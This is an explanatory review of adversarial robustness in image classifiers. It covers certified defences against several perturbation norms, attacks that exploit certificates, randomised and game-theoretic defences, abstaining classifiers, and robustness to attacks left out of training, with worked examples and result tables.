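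- Muon adjusts the update to each matrix of weights so that it has about the same strength in every direction. This limits how much a single update can amplify any one pattern in the input.
- Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first shifts the weights to raise the loss, and then uses the gradient at that point. It looks for weights that still work well after small changes, but computes two gradients per update.

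The table gives union accuracies on CIFAR-10 after training on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise, with test radii of $8/255$, 0.5 and 12. For the first number in each cell, Yan and colleagues used the network saved during training that had the highest $\ell_\infty$ accuracy on a small validation set. The second number is for the network after the last epoch. WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20 are wide convolutional networks, and ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

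| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40.4%, 35.1% | 36.5%, 32.4% | 39.3%, 37.8% | not tested |
| WRN-34-10 | 37.7%, 31.4% | 37.2%, 35.0% | 37.9%, 37.1% | 40.6%, 40.5% |
| WRN-34-20 | 36.5%, 33.3% | 34.7%, 34.6% | 39.2%, 11.1% | not tested |
| ViT-B | 29.6%, 24.8% | 12.0%, 13.5% | 27.0%, 19.2% | 28.0%, 29.0% |
| ViT-L | 32.5%, 26.6% | 11.2%, 10.6% | 28.2%, 21.6% | not tested |

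The choice of optimiser can matter as much as the choice between MAX and MSD. On ViT-B, switching from SGD to AdamW more than halved the union accuracy. Muon roughly matched SGD on the smaller convolutional networks and beat it on the largest. It did worse than SGD on both transformers and on ImageNet, where Yan and colleagues had little computing time to tune it. Under SGD, larger networks did no better than the ResNet-18. This suggests that the training settings didn't suit every architecture equally well, which makes comparisons within a row safer than comparisons between rows.

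These figures are not directly comparable to the 47.0% for MSD, because the $\ell_\infty$ radius here is $8/255$ (about 0.031) instead of 0.03, and the tests differ. AutoAttack alone lowered the MSD figure to 44.1%.

Most of the networks lost accuracy towards the end of training, a problem known as robust overfitting. SAM largely avoided it, but training took longer. With $\ell_2$ noise on WRN-34-10, SAM took about 18.8 hours, compared with 16.8 for Muon.

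The worst case was Muon on WRN-34-20, where union accuracy fell from 39.2% to 11.1%. Nearly all of the drop came from $\ell_1$ noise, against which accuracy fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. Accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ noise fell only from 40.0% to 37.9%, and accuracy against $\ell_2$ noise rose slightly. Monitoring only $\ell_\infty$ accuracy during training would have missed most of the problem, so the validation test used to decide when to stop should include every attack in the union.

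## Can robustness to a union be proved?

The union accuracies reported so far come from running attacks, so a stronger attack could lower any of them. A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated perturbation set changes the classifier's answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but not that the prediction is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images with both a correct prediction and a certificate. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

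The share of images on which a network withstands attacks can be much higher than the share on which it can be proved robust. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, tested an MNIST network adversarially trained on $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise. It withstood all their attacks on 95.1% of images, but they could not certify robustness to the union for any of the 1,000 images they tried. The network may well be robust on most of those images, but this is hard to prove.

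Robustness to a union can, in principle, be proved by proving robustness to each ball in the union. The practical problem is to train networks for which these proofs succeed at useful radii.

### Two ways to get a certificate

Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so most verifiers overestimate what an attacker can do. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel can take, bounds the value of every neuron layer by layer, and certifies the input if the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score.

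Suppose one pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.05 and 0.25. One neuron computes their sum, which lies between 0.45 and 0.85, and another computes the first pixel minus the second, which lies between 0.15 and 0.55. If the correct class's lead is the first neuron minus the second, interval propagation gives a lower bound of $0.45 - 0.55 = -0.1$, so it cannot certify the prediction. But the lead equals twice the second pixel, so it is always at least 0.1. Interval propagation misses this because it bounds each neuron separately, without using the fact that both depend on the same pixels. More precise verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use linear formulas instead of plain ranges, and split the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose.

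Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the label the network gives most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for this method. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the network gives that label with probability at least $p$ under the noise, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 1.16. The guarantee is probabilistic because $p$ is estimated from a sample. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, describe the usual setting as 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

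An $\ell_2$ certificate covers much less $\ell_\infty$ noise than its radius suggests, because the corners of an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions are at an $\ell_2$ distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ from its center. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls this mismatch the most important limit on its certificates. Smoothing can also certify $\ell_\infty$ radii directly, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that theoretical limits keep these radii small.

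### From two norms to every norm in between

Croce and Hein asked how much other noise is covered by proofs for an $\ell_1$ ball of radius $\varepsilon_1$ and an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon_\infty$. They assume that neither ball contains the other, which means $\varepsilon_\infty < \varepsilon_1 < d\,\varepsilon_\infty$. The smallest $\ell_p$ norm outside both balls is

$$\left( \varepsilon_\infty^p + \frac{(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_\infty)^p}{(d-1)^{p-1}} \right)^{1/p}.$$

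An MNIST image has $d = 784$ pixels. With $\varepsilon_1 = 1$ and $\varepsilon_\infty = 0.1$, the $\ell_2$ radius is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.9^2/783} = 0.105$, only slightly larger than the $\ell_\infty$ radius. An attacker can reach the edge of both balls at this radius by changing one pixel by 0.1 and each of the other 783 by about 0.001.

The result is much better if the proofs extend to the convex hull of the two balls, which also contains every point on a straight line between them. The smallest $\ell_p$ norm outside the hull is

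$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\left( \varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q \right)^{1/q}}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$. In the example, $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty = 10$, so $\alpha = 0$ and the $\ell_2$ radius is $1/\sqrt{10} = 0.316$, three times as large as before. The same formula gives 0.46 for $\ell_{1.5}$ and 0.22 for $\ell_3$. The dimension $d$ doesn't appear in it, whereas the radius without the hull shrinks towards $\varepsilon_\infty$ as images get larger. Whenever $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$ is a whole number, the $\ell_2$ radius is $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$, as in the calculation that motivates fine-tuning on only the two extreme norms.

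The hull contains exactly the perturbations that an affine attacker can make by mixing $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise. Because a linear classifier's decision boundary is flat, proofs that it is robust in both balls extend to the whole hull. A curved boundary could cross the part of the hull that lies outside both balls.

A ReLU network's decision boundaries bend, but they are made of flat pieces. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, each score is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The inputs around an image for which this holds form a region with flat walls. Croce and Hein therefore measure the distance from the image to the nearest wall or decision boundary, whichever is closer. They do this once in $\ell_1$ and once in $\ell_\infty$, then use the results as $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_\infty$ in the hull formula. If a verifier instead certifies two balls that extend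 past the walls, only the smaller radius (0.105 in the example) is guaranteed.

### Training networks that have large linear regions

In an ordinary network the walls are usually too close to the image for this to be useful. Croce and Hein's regulariser, MMR-Universal, adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes them away. A wall or decision boundary at distance $r$ from a training image contributes

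$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{r}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the distance the defender wants. With $\gamma = 1$, a wall at distance 0.4 adds 0.6 and a wall beyond distance 1 adds nothing. The penalty covers a chosen number of the nearest walls and all the decision boundaries, each measured in both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. It has no $\ell_2$ term, since the hull result takes care of the norms in between. Pushing the walls away also makes the network easier for general verifiers, because fewer ReLUs can switch within a given ball.

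Croce and Hein evaluated the networks by running such verifiers on all three balls. The table gives the results for MMR-Universal. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and GTS contains German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Radii ($\ell_1$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$) | Clean | Union, under attack | Union, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 97.0% | 87.6% | 79.2% |
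| Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 81.4% | 56.5% | 47.1% |
| GTS | 3, 0.2, $4/255$ | 84.0% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, $2/255$ | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% |

On GTS and CIFAR-10, the last two columns are less than a point apart, so the true union accuracy on the tested images is known almost exactly. No other method in the comparison had a certified union accuracy above 2% on CIFAR-10. But MMR-Universal had lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, both clean and under attack, than adversarial training on all three norms, which reached 64.6% and 42.9%. The adversarially trained network's certified accuracy was zero.

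### Certified training for several norms

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, build on a faster method for a single norm. It uses PGD to find an adversarial point in a slightly reduced ball, then propagates intervals through the network from a small box around that point. The box leaves out most of the ball, so a low training loss does not prove robustness over the whole ball. The certificates come from running α,β-CROWN on the trained network.

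The CURE framework combines the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ losses in several ways. CURE-Max trains on the larger loss, and CURE-Random uses one norm for half of each batch and the other for the rest. CURE-Scratch extends CURE-Max by penalising differences between the two norms' bounds on the class scores, much as RAMP does with logits, and by mixing in the part of an ordinary training update that agrees with the robust update. CURE-Finetune applies the penalty to a network that already has $\ell_\infty$ certificates. The tests also include $\ell_1$ noise, which none of these methods trains on.

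The table gives clean and certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for radii of $8/255$ ($\ell_\infty$), 0.5 ($\ell_2$) and 1 ($\ell_1$).

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CURE-Max | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| CURE-Random | 53.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 34.6% | 24.0% |
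| CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

At these radii, $\ell_\infty$ training gives few $\ell_2$ certificates and $\ell_2$ training gives no $\ell_\infty$ certificates, although it gives many for $\ell_1$ noise. The hull could not supply the missing $\ell_2$ certificates, since an $\ell_1$ radius of 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $8/255$ give an $\ell_2$ radius of only 0.18. With radii of $2/255$, 0.25 and 0.5, however, $\ell_\infty$ training alone had 60.3% certified union accuracy on CIFAR-10, and CURE-Scratch had 61.2%. On CIFAR-100, at the same smaller radii, CURE-Scratch raised it from 14.8% to 30.4%. (The paper's abstract gives 32.0% for MNIST and 25.8% for CIFAR-10, but these are gains over $\ell_\infty$ training in percentage points.)

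Jiang and colleagues describe CURE as the first deterministic framework for certified robustness to several norms. Croce and Hein's older method, MMR-Universal, also gives deterministic certificates, but CURE does much better where the two are comparable. On MNIST, CURE-Scratch had 97.5% certified union accuracy, compared with 79.2% for MMR-Universal. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ radii were the same, and CURE's $\ell_2$ radius was larger (0.5 instead of 0.3).

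Certified accuracy is still far below the accuracy that adversarially trained networks reach under attack. The CIFAR-10 network with learned attack weights had 46.2% union accuracy under AutoAttack, at $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ radii similar to those used for certification and an $\ell_1$ radius of 12 instead of 1. Some of the difference may come from loose proofs, and some from training that sacrifices accuracy to make the proofs work. Jiang and colleagues say that $\ell_1$ certification has looser bounds, requires more computation and has less mature tools than certification for the other two norms.

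Smoothing can also certify robustness in two norms at once. Nandi and colleagues smooth one network twice, with Gaussian noise for $\ell_2$ and uniform noise for $\ell_1$. If the two smoothed classifiers agree on a label, the method uses the larger certified radius in each norm. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average $\ell_1$ radius only slightly, from 0.742 to 0.783, and left the average $\ell_2$ radius at 0.742, counting misclassified images as zero. The method doesn't address $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) improves smoothing certificates for both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ by using uneven noise, but tests each norm separately.

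### Rotations, patches and a few pixels

A verifier needs an exact description of the perturbation set to prove anything about it. That description is easy to give for a norm ball and harder for a rotation, which moves pixels and blends their values. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) study aircraft runway detection, where the camera image may be slightly rotated or scaled. A grid search like Engstrom and colleagues' tests only the listed angles, while a proof must also cover every angle between them.

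Their tool builds on the earlier DeepG, which bounds each pixel's value above and below by straight lines, as functions of the angle. DeepG fits the lower line to a sample of angles, then lowers it to allow for the rest. Suppose that in the middle of an interval the pixel's value is 0.02 above the line, that this gap can change by at most 0.5 per degree, and that the interval extends 0.1 degrees each way. The gap can then fall by at most 0.05, to $-0.03$, so lowering the line by 0.03 makes it a valid bound. Their tool replaces DeepG's slow iterative steps with formulas that suit graphics processors, and is up to 526 times faster.

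Other tools cover more transformations. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes *Semantify-NN*, which adds the parameters of a rotation, translation or colour shift to the network so that verifiers for norm balls can handle them. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers changes of camera viewpoint.

An attacker who may change any $t$ pixels by any amount poses a different problem, because the perturbation set isn't convex. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) computes exact bounds for a linear function over this set by adding up the $t$ most damaging pixel changes. If the worst changes to three pixels lower a score by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, an attacker who can change two of them can lower it by at most 0.9. The bounds also hold for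 the set's convex hull, because a linear function has the same minimum on both. Using these bounds made the leading verifier for such attacks 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

For patches, the description has to include every possible position, and a 2 × 2 patch on CIFAR-10 has 961. Jiang and colleagues certified their networks against such patches, and against small rotations, shears and changes of contrast, without training on any of them. The verifier still needed a full description of each attack. Certified accuracy against the patches on CIFAR-10 was 16.0% for CURE-Random, 10.1% for CURE-Scratch and 0% for training on a single norm. Against the rotations, shears and contrast changes, average certified accuracy was 32.9% for CURE-Scratch and 28.1% for $\ell_\infty$ training.

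### Attacks outside the certified set

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed how an attacker can exploit a certificate without disproving it. Their Shadow Attack makes changes far larger than the certified radius but keeps them smooth and avoids strong colour shifts, so the image still looks natural. It searches for an image that the classifier mislabels and whose close neighbours all get the same wrong label. The defender then computes a certificate for the altered image, and the certificate is true because small changes to that image don't change its label.

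Against smoothed classifiers, the less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every validation image for which the classifier gave an answer. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the altured images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. A defender who took a large radius as evidence that an image was unaltered would therefore have trusted the altered images more, on average. On ImageNet with the same $\sigma$, the altered images had the smaller average radius, 0.38 compared with 0.61.

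## Does it help the defender to randomise or to decline to answer?

The defences described so far aim to give every input one fixed label. A defender who has to deploy a classifier before the attacker acts can instead choose at random among several networks, so that the attacker doesn't know which one will label the input. The defender can also refuse to label inputs that look suspicious.

### Pure and mixed strategies

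In game theory, a pure strategy is a definite choice, such as the defender choosing one classifier or the attacker choosing one rule for altering images. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of several pure strategies, and the player draws one each time. The attacker may know the defender's probabilities but not the result of the draw.

The game here is zero-sum, and moving second is an advantage. If $A(h, a)$ is the accuracy of classifier $h$ under attack $a$, then

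$$\max_h \min_a A(h,a) \;\le\; \min_a \max_h A(h,a).$$

The left side is the accuracy the defender can guarantee by moving first, and the right side is the accuracy the defender can reach by moving second. When the two are equal, that accuracy is the value of the game. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has an equilibrium if both players may use mixed strategies, so the order of moves then makes no difference.

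### A game between two specialists

The MNIST accuracies that Tramèr and Boneh measured for their single-attack specialists can serve as a small game:

| Network | $\ell_\infty$ noise, radius 0.3 | Rotation and translation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise specialist | 91.4% | 0.2% |
| Rotation specialist | 0.0% | 94.6% |

A defender who commits to one network first can guarantee only 0.2%, but would get at least 91.4% if the attacker had to commit first.

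If the defender uses the noise specialist with probability $p$, accuracy is $91.4p$ under noise and $0.2p + 94.6(1-p)$ under rotation. These are equal at $p = 94.6/185.8 \approx 0.51$, where both are about 46.5%. The attacker can limit the defender to the same accuracy by using noise about 51% of the time, so 46.5% is the value of the game.

This calculation is approximate because the published accuracies come from attacks tailored to each network separately. Against the mixture, the attacker must submit one image before the defender draws a network, and noise that fools one specialist may not fool the other, so the mixture could do better than 46.5%. But the attacker could also do more damage than the calculation assumes by choosing between noise and rotation separately for each image. Allowing for both effects, the accuracies in the table imply a union accuracy between about 42% and 49%.

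Randomising is far better than always using one specialist, but much worse than training one network on both attacks, which gave 83.8% union accuracy in the same experiments. No mixture of these two specialists can do much better than 50%, because noise always defeats one of them and rotation almost always defeats the other.

### When does a mixture beat every fixed classifier?

The specialists are only two of the many classifiers a defender could train. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued that randomising helps even when the defender can choose from a very broad class of classifiers. Their game has two labels, and the attacker incurs a small penalty that depends either on how many images it alters or on how far it moves them. It therefore leaves an image alone unless the change can affect the label the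 classifier gives it.

Pinot and colleagues proved that the game between attacker and defender has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The attacker moves images near the decision boundary to the other side. The defender's best reply is to reverse the labels in the strip where those images land, but then the old attack stops working and the attacker needs a new one. They also showed that a defender can improve on any fixed classifier by choosing at random between it and the best reply to the optimal attack on it, using the original most of the time. This helps because an attack that works on one of the two classifiers tends to fail on the other.

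Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, removed the penalty and let the attacker randomise too. They proved that the value of this game is the same whichever side moves first, provided the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition. The theorem guarantees strategies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. An exact equilibrium needs further conditions, which hold, for example, when the defender randomises over a finite list of networks.

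In their example, points lie on a line. Points with label $-1$ are all at 0, points with label $+1$ are split evenly between $-1$ and $1$, and the two labels are equally common. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers $+1$ only to the left of $-1/2$, and the other only to the right of $1/2$. Each has 100% error under attack. If the defender picks one by tossing a coin, the attacker has to move a point at 0 either left or right, and fools the chosen classifier only half the time. The attacker can still move the outer points to 0, where both classifiers answer $-1$, so the total error is 75%.

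*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for this improvement. Under attack, a mixture's error equals the average error of its members minus the average "matching penny gap". For each input, the gap is the share of the mixture that the attacker can fool using a separate perturbation for each member, minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. In the example, the gap is $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$ for points at 0 and zero for the others. Since half the points are at 0, the average gap is 25%, and the error falls from 100% to 75%.

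But a classifier that always answers $-1$ has an error of only 50% in the same example, so the mixture is the best choice only if the defender is restricted to the two original classifiers. More generally, *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proves that the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies when there are two labels, there is no penalty, and the defender can assign labels to inputs in any way.

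Gnecco Heredia and colleagues then showed how to find a good fixed classifier from any two-label mixture. The defender computes the probability that the mixture outputs $+1$ and compares it with a cut-off. In the example, this probability is 50% in the outer regions and zero in the middle. A cut-off below 50% gives a classifier with 100% error under attack, and a higher one gives the classifier that always outputs $-1$, with 50% error. If the cut-off is drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%, the average error is 75%, the same as the mixture's. The same averaging works for any two-label mixture, so some cut-off must do at least as well as the mixture.

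This doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues, whose attacker is subject to a penalty. Randomisation can also still be useful in practice, because the classifier with the cut-off may not belong to the class the defender can train. For a mixture of networks, that classifier is a weighted vote, which requires running every network on each input instead of just one network.

With more than two labels, a mixture can beat every fixed classifier even without a penalty. Take three equally common images, one from each of three classes, and suppose the attacker can turn each pair of them into a shared altered image, making three altered images in all. A fixed classifier gives each altered image one label, so an original is safe only if both of the altered images it can become receive its label. This can be true of at most one original, so the error is at least 67%. A classifier that chooses between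 the two possible labels with equal probability has an error of 50%. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, used graph theory to study problems with several classes and discrete data, and concluded that randomisation can play a crucial role there.

### Randomised networks on CIFAR-10

Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks. They trained one adversarially, then trained the other in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made against the first. The defender uses the second network 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, they reported 55% accuracy for the mixture under $\ell_\infty$ noise of radius 0.031, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On clean images, the mixture's accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the single network.

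The attack in this test seems to have been too weak. If the first network in the mixture is as robust as the single network, an attacker who ignores the second network can limit the mixture's accuracy to at most $0.8 \times 42\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 53.6\%$, even if the second network never makes a mistake. The reported accuracy was 55%. For $\ell_2$ noise of radius 0.8, the single network had 35% accuracy, which gives a ceiling of 48%, but the mixture's reported accuracy was 53%. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that later work found existing methods for building such mixtures more vulnerable than first claimed.

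Meunier and colleagues reported a smaller gain. They trained up to four ResNet-18s together, attacking the current mixture at each step, and adjusted its probabilities during training. Against $\ell_\infty$ noise of radius $8/255$, the mixtures beat ordinary adversarial training by just over one percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

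These tests measure the average error on a single attempt. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that other researchers let the attacker make several attempts and count one misclassification as a success. A randomised defence does much worse under that rule. In the MNIST game, suppose the defender draws a new specialist for each submission, and the attacker submits the same noisy image five times. The chance that the defender draws the noise specialist every time is $0.51^5$, or about 3%. A defender can remove this weakness by fixing the random choices in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that, for classifiers that add random noise to their input, a large enough fixed set of random draws can give a deterministic classifier that performs nearly as well under attack.

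### Can adversarial training fail to settle?

Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not find it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies adversarial training in which the defender and attacker take turns, and the defender finds the best classifier for each set of perturbed data before the attacker responds. The classifier is linear, the attacker uses $\ell_\infty$ noise, and the features are independent given the label.

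Suppose a weak feature has mean 0.01 for label $+1$ and $-0.01$ for label $-1$, and the attacker can add noise of size 0.02. If the classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts its mean for label $+1$ from 0.01 to $-0.01$, and retraining makes the weight negative. The attacker then shifts the mean from its original 0.01 to 0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again. With enough features like this one, the classifier never converges.

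The game still has an equilibrium, and the classifier is the same in every equilibrium. In the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues construct, the attacker shifts the weak feature by only 0.01, which makes its mean zero for both labels, so the feature no longer helps the classifier. Since the classifier ignores the feature, the attacker gains nothing by shifting it further. An attacker penalised for changing the input, as in the game of Pinot and colleagues, would not alter a feature that the classifier ignores. This is one reason the two games have different equilibria.

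Balcan and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with about 2,000 weak features and one strong feature that was right 70% of the time. Taking turns produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They also substituted the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimised the result directly. This gave 70% on both measures, because the classifier relied on the strong feature.

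They repeated the comparison on MNIST with a linear classifier that distinguishes 0s from 1s, under noise of radius $64/255$. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% with direct minimisation and 20% when the attacker and defender took turns. The defender took five gradient steps in each round; with one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training makes new adversarial examples for every update, so it is closer to the one-step version. The result is therefore mainly a warning against training for too long on adversarial examples made for an older version of the network. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) also cautions that existing analyses of equilibria in adversarial training cover only toy models, such as linear classifiers.

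### Declining to answer

A classifier that may abstain only has to avoid giving a wrong label with high confidence, so it doesn't have to find the right label for every altered image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train a network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original. They expected this to help against unforeseen attacks as well. Low confidence can extend to any distance from the original, whereas the confident correct label that ordinary adversarial training enforces throughout the $\ell_\infty$ ball can't sensibly be extended indefinitely beyond it.

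For an altered image $x + \delta$ with $K$ possible classes, the network's target is

$$\lambda \cdot (\text{correct label}) + (1-\lambda) \cdot (\text{probability } 1/K \text{ for every class}), \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)^{10}.$$

With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 100% for the original image, 41% at a tenth of the radius, and about 10%, which is chance level, at half the radius. Half of each training batch is clean images, so the network still learns to label those confidently. At test time, it rejects any image if its confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the network rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly.

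Abstaining can also avoid a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose two inputs with different labels are exactly $\varepsilon$ apart and make up 40% and 60% of the data. Ordinary adversarial training assigns both labels to the same points, so its lowest possible clean error is 40%, reached by misclassifying the rarer input. Confidence-calibrated training can label both correctly.

The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Both methods trained only on $\ell_\infty$ noise of radius 0.03, and the ordinary networks could reject images too. The $\ell_0$ attack limits how many pixels can change, and the frame attack can change the pixels in a three-pixel-wide border by any amount.

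| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, calibrated | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 (used in training) | 59.9% | 68.4% | 48.3% | 39.1% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.06 | 90.3% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 53.1% |
| $\ell_2$, 2 | 98.3% | 52.2% | 99.5% | 29.0% |
| $\ell_1$, 24 | 98.0% | 58.8% | 99.8% | 31.7% |
| $\ell_0$, 10 | 72.3% | 23.0% | 89.4% | 3.5% |
| Frame | 79.6% | 66.1% | 26.0% | 3.7% |

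Calibrated training greatly improved robustness to attacks in other norms. Its clean error on CIFAR-10 was 6.7%, compared with 18.3% for ordinary adversarial training. But low confidence did not extend reliably to larger perturbations of the same type. Doubling the $\ell_\infty$ radius on CIFAR-10 raised the error to 92.4%, slightly higher than with ordinary adversarial training.

The method did best on images made from random noise, which Stutz and colleagues altered to make the network as confident as possible. The calibrated networks rejected all of these images, while the ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted 72.5%.

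### Counting rejected images

The error rates in the table are not ordinary robust errors. For a threshold $\tau$, Stutz and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\text{images with a permitted version that gets a wrong label with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{images with a permitted version that gets any label with confidence} \ge \tau}.$$

The calculation excludes an image if the network rejects every permitted version of it. If the network accepts at least one version, the image counts as an error only when the attacker can find a version that the network confidently misclassifies.

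Suppose a network accepts 100 unaltered images, and the attacker can get confident wrong answers on 50 of them, so the error is 50%. If the attacker can also push the network's confidence on the other 50 below the threshold, the error is still 50%, although the network no longer answers any attacked image correctly. This is a realistic concern because calibrated training deliberately lowers confidence on altered images. The measure suits a system that sends rejected images to a person for review. It understates the harm if the attacker benefits from stopping the system from working. Also, 100% minus this error is not comparable to the union accuracies of networks that always answer.

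### Attacking a classifier that can abstain

Ordinary PGD is a poor test of a classifier that rejects low-confidence inputs, because it lowers confidence in the correct label and the network may reject the result. Stutz and colleagues instead maximise the confidence of the most likely wrong label. Their attack keeps a step only if it raises this confidence, and otherwise tries a smaller one.

They used the same kind of attack on two earlier detectors, neither of which was trained against it. On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ noise of radius 0.03, the detectors had errors of 99.0% and 94.1%, compared with 68.4% for the calibrated network.

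The calibrated network was also unusually hard to attack, which makes its results less certain. On SVHN, the most successful single run gave an error of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each image over seven attacks and 84 restarts raised it to 39.1%. For a network adversarially trained on half clean and half altered images, the same method raised the error only from 52.1% to 56.0%. Because the extra runs found so many new errors in the calibrated network, a better attack could well find more.

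## When does robustness carry over to attacks absent from training?

The confidence-calibrated networks were trained only on $\ell_\infty$ noise, yet they resisted several other attacks fairly well. No method can guarantee robustness to every unseen attack, because different attackers may require opposite defences even when the training data is the same.

A simplified version of an example by Lechner and colleagues shows the problem. Inputs are points on a line. Half the data belong to one class and lie at $-3$, the other half belong to a second class and lie at $3$, and the classifier separates them with a single cut-off. One attacker can move the left-hand points up to 5 units to the right, so resisting it requires a cut-off above 2. Another can move the right-hand points up to 5 units to the left, which requires a cut-off below $-2$. The unaltered data are the same in both cases. Whatever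 cut-off the defender picks, at least one of these attackers can fool the classifier on half the inputs.

When a defender trains only on clean images, the source set contains just $x$, and a low loss on it does not limit the loss over a larger target set. Any guarantee for the target set requires either an assumption that links the two sets or some access to the attacker.

### The gap between two attacks

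In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai and colleagues look for such an assumption. They take a source set $S$ that lies inside the target set $T$, and ask how much higher the attacker can push the loss than the defender saw in training. Write $\hat{L}_S(f)$ for the average worst-case loss of a network $f$ on its training images, and $L_S(f)$ and $L_T(f)$ for the expected worst-case losses on new images. The gap between $\hat{L}_S(f)$ and $L_T(f)$ has two parts:

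$$\text{sample part} = L_S(f) - \hat{L}_S(f), \qquad \text{attack part} = L_T(f) - L_S(f).$$

The sample part is the usual difference between training and test performance, and learning theorists had already bounded it. The attack part comes from the attacker's extra options and would remain even with unlimited training images.

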